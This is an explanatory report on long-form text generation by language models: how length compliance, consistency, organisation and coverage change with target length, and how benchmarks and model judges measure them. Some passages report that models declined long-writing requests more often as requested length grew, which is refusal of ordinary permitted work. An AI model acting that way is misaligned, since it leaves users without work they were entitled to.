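# Long-form text generation by language models: how quality changes with length, and whether planning first helps

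## Long-form generation and what counts as quality

Long-form text generation is the use of a language model to write a text of several thousand words or more, such as a novel, a literature review or a policy report, in answer to one request. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that over 1% of prompts in a public log of ChatGPT conversations explicitly asked for more than 2,000 words, which was about as much as the models of that year would write. Later, in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) work on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, up to the length of a full novel.

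A long text can be harder to write than a short one even if its individual sentences are no harder. Each sentence must be consistent with much more text, and the whole needs a structure that can't be seen by reading a single paragraph.

### How a model writes a long text

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words split into several tokens. Google estimates that 100 tokens in its Gemini models equal about 60 to 80 English words. The rate varies between models because each developer splits text differently, so Bai and colleagues count words (or characters, for Chinese) when they compare the lengths of different models' outputs.

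Writing is a loop. The model takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text so far ends "The letter arrived on a", then "Tuesday" might get a high probability and "because" almost none. A sampling procedure picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the loop runs again on the slightly longer text. Written out, the probability of a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ given a prompt $p$ is

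$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid p, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which just says that each token depends on the prompt and on every token before it. A 10,000-word story takes about 13,000 turns of this loop.

Within a single call (one request to the model and the one response it returns), a model can only add tokens and can't delete or change earlier ones. A novelist who finds in chapter nine that the plot needs a locked door can go back and put the lock into chapter two. A model writing the novel in one call can have a character remember the lock or leave the problem unfixed, but it can't revise chapter two. The same limit applies to smaller commitments. Once the model has written "there are five reasons for this", it has to come up with five, whether or not it had already worked out five when it wrote the sentence.

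One partial workaround is reasoning text, which many current models write for themselves before they answer. In it, a model can try out a plan, find a fault in it and start again. The same loop produces this text, so nothing in it disappears either, but the answer the reader sees starts only after the reasoning ends. Another workaround is to call the model again and ask for a revision, which takes a program or a person outside the single call.

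The loop also determines where the text ends. One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the answer, and generation stops when the model picks it. The loop doesn't count words or check the total against the requested length, so the length depends on when the end token becomes the likely next token.

### What a model can read, what it may write, and what it writes

Three lengths are easy to confuse. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including the prompt and the text it is writing. The output limit is the maximum number of tokens the model can generate in one call. The third is the length of the text the model actually writes, which can be far below both.

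The context window is usually by far the largest number and the one that tends to appear in announcements. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a context window of 1 million tokens and an output limit of 128,000 for all four of its models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives similar figures, with a window of 1,050,000 tokens, a maximum input of 922,000 and a maximum output of 128,000. The maximum input and output add up to exactly the full window, so the longest permitted prompt still leaves room for the longest permitted answer. At 1.3 tokens per word, 128,000 tokens is a little under 100,000 words, so these limits would allow either company's models to write a novel in one call.

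Other models have very different ratios of input to output. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) lists a window of up to 1 million tokens and an output limit of 64,000 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google replaced in October 2026. That model's input could be about sixteen times as long as its output. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, but that the input, the reasoning text and the answer all share one window of that size. A user who pastes in 300,000 tokens of source material has about 750,000 left for everything else.

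The limit can also depend on how the user sends the request. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists the usual 128,000 tokens for an ordinary call to the model and 300,000 for a test version of the company's batch interface, which handles requests in bulk.

A model can stop well short of its output limit. In *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user describes a Gemini 3 model that ended its answers at around 3,000 tokens although its stated limit was 65,536. The system reported an ordinary stop, meaning that the model had produced its end marker and the limit had not cut it off. One complaint doesn't establish how common this is, but it does show why we can't learn from a specification sheet how much a model will write when someone asks for a long text.

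### Four meanings of quality

Researchers use "quality" to mean many different things. Four aspects matter here, because a text can get worse on one as it gets longer while staying the same on the others.

Length compliance is how close the length of a generated text comes to the target length, which is the number of words or tokens requested in the prompt. A model fails to comply when, for example, a user asks for a 10,000-word article on the history of the Roman Empire and it writes 1,900 words. The acceptable margin is a matter of convention. Wan and Chen accept a story within 20% of the target, or 8,000 to 12,000 words for a target of 10,000.

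Consistency means that no part of the text contradicts another. A story is inconsistent if a character loses her left hand in chapter three and has both hands in chapter twenty. A report is inconsistent if it gives a budget of 40 million in the summary and 45 million in the body. A consistent text can still be wrong, for example if a report gives the same incorrect figure throughout.

The case for expecting length alone to cause problems is clearest for consistency. Wan and Chen argue that characters, events and planted clues accumulate roughly in proportion to a story's length, and every new passage has to fit with all of them, so the total burden grows faster than the length. As a rough illustration, ten chapters make 45 pairs that could conflict, while forty chapters make 780, about seventeen times as many. Most of those pairs have little to do with each other, and a careful writer could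 keep track of the ones that do, so the argument gives a reason to look for a decline but doesn't show that one occurs.

Organisation covers the order of the material, how it is divided between sections, and whether a reader can follow how one part leads to the next. A badly organised report might explain the same term in sections two, five and seven, and introduce its main argument only after the conclusion. A report can have these faults even if every paragraph is fine by itself and no two sentences contradict each other.

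Topical coverage is how much of the subject the text deals with, and in what depth. An 8,000-word history of the Roman Empire fails on coverage if it gives 6,000 words to the emperors from Augustus to Nero and never reaches the third century. What counts as full coverage depends on the request, so measuring it requires some account of what the text should contain.

The four can conflict. The easiest way to avoid contradictions is to write less, so a model that writes 2,000 tidy words for a 10,000-word request may look excellent on consistency because its text is short. Padding brings the text up to its target length, but it adds repetition, which harms organisation, and doesn't improve coverage.

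Published scores rarely match these categories exactly. Bai and colleagues score length with a formula and everything else with a model judge, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of human readers. They tell the judge to ignore length and score relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. "Breadth and depth" is close to topical coverage, "coherence" covers much of organisation and some of consistency, and "reading experience" is largely about the prose. The average of all six can stay level while one of them falls. Wan and Chen report consistency and writing quality separately, which makes their numbers easier to interpret. Model judges are cheap enough to score thousands of long texts, but they have weaknesses, especially on very long ones.

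### Writing directly and writing from an outline

The simplest way to get a long text is direct generation, in which one call to the model writes the whole text without a separate planning step. The most studied alternative is outline-first writing, in which the model writes a plan and then writes the text from it, usually one section per call.

Bai and colleagues' AgentWrite, for example, first has the model break the user's request into a list of paragraphs, each with a main point and a target length of 200 to 1,000 words. It then calls the model once for each paragraph, supplying the original request, the full plan and the text written so far, and joins the results. According to Wan and Chen, most systems for writing long stories have the same two stages, but work in chapters instead of paragraphs. Some systems give the model all the earlier text when it starts a new piece, while others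 give it only a summary.

A plan should help for two reasons. First, it sets the overall structure before any prose exists to constrain it. The plan can outline the whole text in a few hundred words, so a bad one is easy to discard. Second, it splits the job into short pieces. A model that tends to stop after 2,000 words can still contribute to a 20,000-word text if each call asks for 800 words, and the program making the calls manages the total length.

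However, a plan can become outdated. Wan and Chen object that an outline is static and coarse, so it can't constrain later chapters with the concrete details that emerge during writing. Suppose the outline has two brothers leave town by boat in chapter twelve, but in chapter seven the model writes a fire that destroys the harbour and every boat in it. When it reaches chapter twelve, the model must either depart from the outline or contradict chapter seven. If the program shows it only the outline, it will contradict chapter seven. Revising the outline along the way could prevent this, but then the structure is no longer fixed early, which is a main reason for having an outline.

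A separate planning step may also repeat work that the model does anyway. A model that writes reasoning text can draft an outline there and follow it in the same call. This still counts as direct generation under the definition above, because no separate step produced the plan. Such planning is also hard to avoid with current models. Anthropic lists thinking, its name for reasoning text, as always on for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Even without reasoning text, a model's internal computation may partly represent where the text is going. To the extent that either of these happens, asking for an outline first requires extra calls and adds little benefit. That extent has to be measured, and it may well differ between the models of 2024 and those of 2026.

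Training affects how long a model's texts are and how well it plans them. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give, and from these the model learns, among other things, how long an answer normally is. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring method grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a model judge, and it can reward a text for reaching its target length. Developers can use either method to produce a model that writes longer texts in one call or plans better before it writes, so an advantage from outlining found in one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

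### Two questions

This report covers how the four aspects of quality change as the target length grows, and whether planning first gives a better text than writing directly. People often treat these as one question, reasoning that long texts lose coherence and therefore need a plan.

Wan and Chen's notation helps keep the questions about length and planning separate. They write a generated story as $S = \pi_\theta(p, L)$, where $p$ is the prompt, $L$ the target length, $\theta$ the language model, or backbone, and $\pi$ the workflow, the procedure that calls the model. The question about length is what happens when $L$ changes and everything else stays the same. Answering it requires running the same backbone and workflow at several lengths, with a measurement that means the same thing at 10,000 words as at 100,000. The question about planning is what happens when $\pi$ changes from a single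 call to an outline and a series of calls, with the same length and backbone. If the planned texts come from a stronger model than the direct ones, a researcher can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the model.

Evidence about how quality changes with length doesn't settle whether planning helps. Consistency might fall steadily as texts get longer, and an outline might not help because the contradictions are in details too small for it to mention. Or an outline might improve organisation at 3,000 words even if that length causes no problems. Whether planning becomes more useful as texts get longer is a separate question, and answering it requires a study that varies both length and workflow.

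## Measuring quality across texts of different lengths

To compare the quality of texts of different lengths, we need to know what to divide the number of faults by, and whether the person or program doing the scoring finds faults equally well at each length. Suppose a reader finds two contradictions in a 2,000-word story and twenty in a 50,000-word one. The longer story has ten times as many, but fewer than half as many per word. The reader has probably also missed more of them in the longer story, because checking its last chapter means remembering everything before it. Scores out of ten are hard to compare for the same reasons. An 8 for the short story may come from weighing every scene, and an 8 for the long one from a general impression.

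### The length score

Length compliance is the easiest of the four aspects to measure, since a program can count words. Bai and colleagues turn the count into a length score from 0 to 100. If $l$ is the target length and $l'$ the length the model produced, the score is

$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{l'/l - 1}{3}\right) & \text{if } l' > l \\[2ex] 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{l/l' - 1}{2}\right) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

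If a prompt asks for 10,000 words and the model writes 6,000, then $l/l'$ is 1.67. Subtracting 1 and halving gives 0.33, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.67, or a score of about 67. If the model writes 2,000 words, $l/l'$ is 5 and the same calculation gives −1, so the score is 0. Anything under 3,333 words gets 0. The penalty for writing too much is smaller, because Bai and colleagues think that overlong texts are usually less of a problem. A 14,000-word answer also misses the target by 4,000 words, but it scores 87.

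The length score depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, so 600 words for a 1,000-word request also scores 67. This makes it one of the few measures that mean the same thing at every target length. Its average can still mislead, because a model that averages 50 might write half the requested length every time, or it might hit the target on half the requests and stop after a page on the rest. The score also doesn't distinguish between answers that fall somewhat short of a third of the requested length and those that barely start. For a 10,000-word request, 3,000 words and 300 words both score zero.

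### Rubrics, and models that stop early

Most studies measure everything except length with a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what earns a high or low mark on each. A language model marks the text on each criterion, and the average mark is the quality score.

Quality scores that ignore length can mislead when a model stops early. On requests for more than 4,000 words, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, a length score of 0 and a quality score of 78.7 out of 100. The zero means that every one of its texts was less than a third of the requested length. LongWriter-9B, a small model they had trained to write long texts, scored 80.3 for length and 77.3 for quality on the same requests. GPT-4 Turbo looks slightly better on quality alone because the judge had instructions to ignore length and so did not penalize texts for being too short.

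A chart of quality against requested length can mislead when a model doesn't write the length requested. If a model writes 1,500 words whatever the request, its quality line will be roughly flat, and someone might conclude that it writes as well at 10,000 words as at 1,000. One fix is to grade only texts that reach their target length, as Wan and Chen do. The quality score then excludes texts that fell short, so readers also need to know how often that happened.

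Another option is to combine the scores so that a failure on one lowers the total. Bai and colleagues take the ordinary average of length and quality, which gives GPT-4 Turbo 39 on those long requests. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$ for two scores $a$ and $b$. Scores of 80 and 20 have an ordinary average of 50 but a harmonic mean of 32, and if either score is 0, the harmonic mean is 0.

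LongWeave replaces most of the open-ended judging with a checklist that grows with the requested length. In one of its tasks, a program invents a person and a network of facts about them, and the model has to write a biography that includes all of them. Longer requests come with more facts. A judge only has to decide whether each fact is in the text, which is a much narrower question than whether the biography has breadth and depth. A model that stops early can't do well unless it crams the facts in. However, the tasks are artificial, the targets stop at 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words), and the checklist can't measure whether the biography is worth reading.

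Wan and Chen use an open-ended rubric in which the judge writes five criteria for each story prompt, and they reuse the same five at every target length. For a story told entirely in dialogue, one criterion is how gradually the conversation reveals a stranger's true nature. Reusing the criteria prevents longer stories from getting an easier rubric, but it doesn't guarantee equal strictness, because the judge still has to sum up its judgment in one whole number per criterion, whether the story has 10,000 words or 100,000.

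### Error density

Contradictions are easier to count than quality. Error density is the number of detected contradictions per 10,000 words. For a story of $W$ words in which a judge detects $E$ contradictions, it is

$$D = \frac{E}{W / 10{,}000}$$

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure of contradiction density, the number of contradictions per 10,000 words, so that models would not be penalised simply for writing more. An 8,000-word story with two contradictions has a density of 2.5, and a 50,000-word story with ten has a density of 2. The paper also introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

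Dividing the number of contradictions by length gives a story without contradictions a density of 0 whether it has 800 words or 8,000, although the longer story is a much greater achievement. Averaging densities across stories makes this problem worse. In an example by Li and colleagues, a model writes five stories with six contradictions in 32,800 words, or 1.83 per 10,000 words. Their formula for a model's overall score averages the densities of the individual stories, which gives only 1.43, because an 800-word story without contradictions counts as much as a 10,000-word story with three. A model can therefore improve its average by sometimes ending a story early.

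To compensate, Li and colleagues also rank the models on each prompt by $W/(1+E)$, the word count divided by one more than the number of contradictions. This puts the clean 8,000-word story well ahead of the clean 800-word one. It also treats a 10,000-word story with one contradiction as equal to a clean 5,000-word story, which reflects a judgement about how bad a contradiction is rather than a measurement.

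Contradiction density also depends on what counts as one contradiction. ConStory-Bench sorts errors into 19 types, such as mismatched appearances or conflicting dates. According to Wan and Chen, its released code counts how many of these types occur in a story, so three characters with changing eye colours count once. Wan and Chen report this figure and the total number of contradictions separately. Counting types tends to make long texts look better because the count can't exceed 19. A 10,000-word story can have up to 19 types per 10,000 words, but a 100,000-word novel can have at most 1.9, however many contradictions it contains.

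### How the ConStory checker works

Li and colleagues detect contradictions with a program called ConStory-Checker, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. It works in four steps.

1. The judge goes through the story with a separate prompt for each of five categories (characters, factual details, timeline and plot, the rules of the story's world, and narrative style) and extracts passages that might conflict with something else.
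2. It compares the extracted passages in pairs and labels each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradictory pair, it records both quotations, its reasoning and the type of error.
4. It puts the results into a structured file with the exact position of each quotation, so that a person can look it up.

In one story, a character named Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6, but in paragraph 17 he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes". Requiring two quotations makes a report like this easy to verify. But the labels don't allow for intentional contradictions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can't tell a surprise ending or deliberately delayed information from a mistake.

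The checker was tested on 200 stories that a language model wrote with a total of 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each of five categories. It reported 622 errors, 550 of which matched planted ones. It therefore found 55% of the planted errors (its recall), and 88% of its reports were correct (its precision). Recall was lowest for narrative style, at 35%.

Two professional web novelists also read all 200 stories. *Lost in Stories* reports their recall as 17.1% in its text but as an average of 13.9% in its results table. By either figure, the checker found at least three times as many errors as they did. However, this does not show a limit on human ability.

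Each novelist checked the 200 stories within two days, for a dollar a story. At ten hours a day, that leaves six minutes per story, including copying out the quotations and classifying each error. The result is good evidence that quick, cheap human reading misses most contradictions, but we can infer little from it about what a careful editor would find.

A checker that misses 45% of contradictions can still compare texts of different lengths fairly if it misses about 45% at every length. Li and colleagues tested theirs on only one set of stories, so we can't tell from their results whether it would miss the same share in a novel.

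### Why the density falls when a judge reads a whole novel

Wan and Chen found that it probably doesn't hold. They had a judge read complete stories by an earlier version of their writing system, on 20 prompts, and got these averages:

| Target length | Contradictions reported per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Error types per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 | 1.47 |
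| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Going by the last column, the system improved by about 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words and by about 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000. Counting every contradiction gives smaller improvements of 26% and 31%. As the stories became five times as long, the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions.

Wan and Chen's explanation is that a judge lists only some of the errors in a very long text. The table alone can't rule out that the longer stories really were more consistent. But when Wan and Chen later had a judge examine only the last tenth or so of 100,000-word stories by the finished system, it reported about 7 contradictions per 10,000 words, roughly eight times the rate in the table. The two runs differed in other ways too, so the shorter span may not account for the whole increase. Still, it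 would be surprising if the finished system made eight times as many errors as its predecessor.

Similar evidence exists outside fiction. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests how well models detect errors in financial documents, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The models scored 58% to 60% on short research reports, 15% on prospectuses for stock listings and 10% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the test. Bond prospectuses differ from research reports in more than length, so length may not explain the whole drop.

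### Judging only the last 10,000 words

Wan and Chen address this by keeping the span that the judge has to search about the same size at every length. They insert a marker before the last few chapters and tell the judge to report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The judge still reads the whole story and can use any earlier passage as evidence. In a 100,000-word novel with 40 chapters, the marker goes before the last four, which make up about 10,000 words. If a character loses her left hand in chapter 3, the judge should report a contradiction if she has both hands in chapter 38, but not if she has both in chapter 20. The density formula then uses only the word count of the final chapters.

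The windows being compared have to be close in size, because a judge reports more errors per word in a smaller one. At 20,000 words, one system's chapters were shorter than another's, so its last seven would have come to 9,300 words against 10,500 for the other. Wan and Chen used its last eight instead, because the smaller window would have favoured their own system by making this one look worse.

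Even with equal windows, the comparison isn't perfect. At 10,000 words the window is the entire story, including the opening chapters, which have almost no earlier text to contradict. At 20,000 words and above it contains only later chapters. Density should therefore rise somewhat from 10,000 to 20,000 words even if the model is equally reliable throughout. The method also ignores contradictions that arise in the middle of a novel. Finally, the judge looks for abandoned plot threads across the whole story, not just the window, but the formula still divides by the words in the window, which inflates their share as stories get longer. Wan and Chen also report the figures without abandoned threads.

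The judge only has to search the window for new errors, but it still has to remember the text that came before. To report the restored hand in chapter 38 as an error, it has to recall chapter 3, some 90,000 words earlier. If judges forget early chapters, a novel will again look more consistent than it is.

Wan and Chen tested for this by planting pairs of contradictory statements in finished stories. The later statement was always inside the window, and the earlier one was just before the window, halfway back or in the opening chapter, up to 101,000 words away. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found all 120 contradictions and put 119 in the right category, with no decline at greater lengths or distances. An earlier, weaker judge's detection rate had fallen from 93% at 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% at 50,000 to 100,000. Each new judge needs its own test, because one that misses more contradictions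 in longer texts would make long novels appear more consistent than they are.

Wan and Chen point out that the planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the near-perfect result doesn't show that the judge finds subtle contradictions equally well at every length. They also planted 24 pairs of mutually consistent statements, and the judge wrongly reported 6 of them as contradictions of the type in question. None of the 6 were in the 10,000-word texts, but with only six pairs at each length this could easily be chance. The judge also tended to report the same planted contradiction under several types, about four on average, so the full count of contradictions includes many duplicates.

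### Why densities from different studies don't compare

Li and colleagues report average densities from 0.1 to 3.7 for the models and systems they tested, while Wan and Chen's are mostly between 5 and 12. Both studies evaluated DOME, a system that writes stories from an outline and a database of facts. It scored 1.0 in Li and colleagues' study and, counting error types, 6.9 or 9.6 in Wan and Chen's, depending on the backbone. The backbones differ between the studies, so the judge may not explain the whole gap, but DOME is unlikely to have become that much less consistent.

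The wording of the judge's instructions can also have a large effect. In a side experiment on 20 stories of 10,000 words, Wan and Chen compared two versions of their prompt. Both told the judge to report only errors after a marker, but one version omitted the marker and the other placed it before the first chapter. With the marker in place, the same judge flagged nearly three times as many possible errors in the same stories, with about the same accuracy. It caught 91% of the errors that Wan and Chen confirmed by hand, compared with 38% without the marker.

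A density of 5 therefore means little by itself. Two densities can be meaningfully compared if the same judge produced both, using the same instructions and window size.

### How far model judges and human raters agree

Ratings of overall quality are harder to verify than contradictions, which can be looked up. The usual test is whether a model judge agrees with human experts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 1,966 texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, or 7,000 words, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. For most of these texts, the judge's score is how often it agrees with the experts on which of two texts is better.

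The best combination of judge and instructions agreed with the experts 67% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two texts. Judges did better when they had a reference, such as a correct answer or an expert's report on the same question. The best judge reached 64% on stories, which have no such reference. A rubric raised agreement from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it on the content of scientific surveys.

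How hard a text is to judge seems to depend at least as much on its type as on its length. Chen and colleagues sorted each set of texts by length and compared the shortest quarter with the longest. Agreement fell with length for the surveys, for one of the two sets of research reports and for long chains of reasoning. It showed no consistent trend for medical reviews, and some judges did better on longer stories.

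One of their cases shows how length can mislead a model judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecules' orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, covered the simulation software at length and spent only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge scored it 9.26, while the human experts scored it 5.87. If judges often mistake length for coverage, padding will raise a long text's score, and a study could wrongly conclude that quality holds up as texts get longer. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that write research reports, lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases of model judges, along with sensitivity to the order of the answers and a preference for systems similar to the judge.

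Chen and colleagues measured the effect of order by showing model judges each pair of stories twice, in opposite orders. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, chose the same position both times in 79% of pairs, which means it chose a different story each time. GPT-5.2 did this in 46% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%. Running every comparison in both orders reduces this bias. A judge's preference for text from similar models is harder to remove, and it could affect Wan and Chen's results because their judge belongs to the same model family as one of their two backbones. They included a backbone from another company partly for this reason.

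All of this relies on human ratings as the standard, but researchers often describe them in too little detail for readers to assess them. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 for 20 details that readers need to interpret or repeat a human evaluation. The median paper reported 7, although Mei and colleagues would expect 15 or 16 from most studies. Only 46% reported how well the raters agreed, and none calculated in advance how many texts they would need to detect a difference. The most common number of raters was three.

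These figures cover only what the papers reported, so they don't show that the ratings were wrong. They also include dialogue and summaries as well as long documents. But a rating of a long text depends heavily on how much the rater read and what the instructions were, and about half of the papers don't give the instructions. Wan and Chen used no human raters. They draw conclusions only about the scores and don't claim that readers would prefer the higher-scoring novels.

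## Whether models write as much as they are asked to

In 2024, Bai and colleagues could not get any of the eight models they tested to write much more than 2,000 words, however many they asked for. They set eight tasks, four in English and four in Chinese, and requested each one at six lengths from 1,000 to 30,000 words. Every answer ended before reaching the developer's output limit, so those limits weren't the cause. Above 10,000 words, asking for more produced less text, because the models refused more of the requests.

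Some newer models write far more than 2,000 words, so this ceiling no longer holds. Its cause still matters because it shows what determines how much a model writes.

### How training data set the ceiling

Bai and colleagues suspected supervised fine-tuning. Before that stage, a model has already read documents much longer than 2,000 words, but the example answers it then learns from are rarely that long. To test this, they made three versions of the 180,000 chat examples that GLM-4-9B's developer used to fine-tune it, each without the answers above a different maximum length. They trained GLM-4-9B on each version, then asked the resulting models for texts of up to 4,000 words.

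| Longest answer allowed in training | Examples kept | Longest texts the model then wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The training sets in the last two rows differ by only about 3,400 examples, yet the extra examples doubled the length of the model's texts. So for GLM-4-9B, the limited length of the training answers caused the limit on output length. Applying this to the other models means assuming that their training data also lacked long answers. That is plausible, because many developers built their training sets from other models' answers, which would have had the same limit.

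To fix this, Bai and colleagues added longer examples to the training data. No model would write them in one call, so they had GPT-4o produce 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words with AgentWrite, their system that outlines a text before writing it. They mixed these into the 180,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on the mixture could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single call. On requests for more than 4,000 words, GLM-4-9B scored 80 for length when trained with the long examples and 0 without them. Fewer than 100 of the new texts had 20,000 words or more, which may be why the models stopped at around that length.

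However, training on long examples doesn't always work. Bai and colleagues also took 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, much of it scraped from the web, and had a model write a request that each text could have answered. A model trained on these pairs still scored 0 on requests for more than 4,000 words. On requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words it scored 18, below the 26 of a model trained without added long examples. They blame messy texts and invented requests that didn't resemble what users ask for. So output length doesn't depend only on the longest answer in the training data. The model presumably also has to learn which requests call for a long answer.

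The training procedure matters too. If it averages the prediction error within each example before averaging across examples, a word in a 10,000-word text counts a tenth as much as a word in a 1,000-word text. Bai and colleagues found that this hurt long writing, so they gave every token equal weight. They then had the model write four answers to each of a set of long requests, graded the answers partly on length score, and trained the model to prefer the best one. This raised its length score on requests for more than 4,000 words from 80 to 90.

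### Where compliance broke down in 2025

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested 26 models on the 10,800 prompts of *LIFEBench* (2025). The prompts are built from 360 tasks in English and Chinese, covering questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. Each task is given with ten lengths, doubling from 16 words to 8,192, and each length is used as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum.

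For exact targets, they use their own version of the length score. If $d$ is the produced length minus the target length, divided by the target length, the score is

$$S = \begin{cases} 100\, e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\, e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

*LIFEBench*'s formula is much stricter than Bai and colleagues'. A 6,000-word answer to a 10,000-word request scores 67 on theirs and 14 on *LIFEBench*'s. An answer 20% too short, which Wan and Chen would accept, scores 37 on *LIFEBench*. A low *LIFEBench* score can therefore mean anything from a moderate shortfall to almost no text, and the average deviation in the last column below helps to tell these apart.

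| Model | 128 words | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | Average deviation at 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 82 | 78 | 74 | 67 | 17 | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning text | 77 | 58 | 53 | 47 | 36 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 37 | 48 | 54 | 39 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning text | 66 | 64 | 61 | 50 | 33 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 69 | 17 | 4 | 2 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62 | 65 | 26 | 5 | 2 | 84% |
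| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 36 | 58 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 87% |
| LongWriter-9B | 37 | 30 | 31 | 46 | 34 | 35% |

The scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4-9B-Chat all drop sharply between 1,024 and 2,048 words, roughly as expected from the 2024 ceiling. The first four models in the table keep their scores up for longer, but none of the 26 scored above 40 at 8,192 words. LongWriter-9B, which Bai and colleagues trained from the same base model as GLM-4-9B-Chat, does far better than that model at long lengths but worse at 1,024 words, where it missed the target by 66% on average, compared with 16% for GLM-4-9B-Chat. Training on long examples seems to have made it somewhat worse at controlling the length of shorter texts.

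The wording of the request made a large difference for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It missed an exact target of 8,192 words by 66% on average, but when the prompt asked for at least 8,192 words, it fell short by 12%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because an overlong answer counts as perfect when the target is a minimum. Still, the second figure shows that o3-mini could write about 8,000 words. The wording hardly mattered for GPT-4o, which fell 83% short of the minimum.

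Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in LongWeave. When asked for 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Qwen-Long wrote an average of about 650, 950, 1,360 and 1,730. Each doubling of the target lengthened the text by less than half, so the share of the requested length it produced fell from 65% to 22%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the maximum output lengths that developers advertise. They asked each model for at least 32,768 words, or roughly its advertised limit if that was lower, and removed answers that had reached their length by repetition. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently met the request even in their longest 10% of answers. Only two, both Qwen models, did so in their longest 25%. The Qwen models were asked for much less than o3-mini, because their advertised limit was 8,192 tokens and o3-mini's was 100,000. Nearly all the models that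 failed stopped far below their limits.

Models miss length targets partly because they don't accurately track how much they have written. When Zhang and colleagues had models add a word count at the end of each answer, the models tended to exceed short targets and underreport their length, and to fall short of long targets and overreport it. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported whatever number the prompt had asked for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes drafted an answer in its reasoning, counted the words and tried again. This helped somewhat with short texts but didn't work for long ones, where counting a full draft means first writing several thousand words of reasoning.

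Some failures look more like refusals than miscounting. When asked for more than 4,096 words, models more often broke off early or declined the task, and at 8,192 words they did so in more than 10% of cases on average. In 21 of the 26 models, the length score also fell when the prompt contained more source text for the same task.

### Asking for the same text several times

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses VOLTBench, which gives a model each prompt five times to test whether the length of its answers varies. The prompts ask for 5 to 500 numbered sections, such as chapters of a novel, days of a diary or functions of a software library, up to a total of about 100,000 words.

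If the runs produce texts of $L_1, \dots, L_N$ words with an average of $\mu$, and the target is $L$ words, the two main measures are

$$\text{volatility} = \frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i - \mu)^2}, \qquad \text{mean length accuracy} = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\mu - L|}{L}\right)$$

Volatility is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. Mean length accuracy measures how close the average is to the target. These are the results for 100 sections, where the target works out to 20,000 words.

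| Model | Average words | Volatility | Mean length accuracy | Average sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 31.6% | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 9.3% | 21 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 55.5% | 6.5% | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 6.0% | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 4.8% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 2.2% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 350 | 26.5% | 1.7% | 4 |
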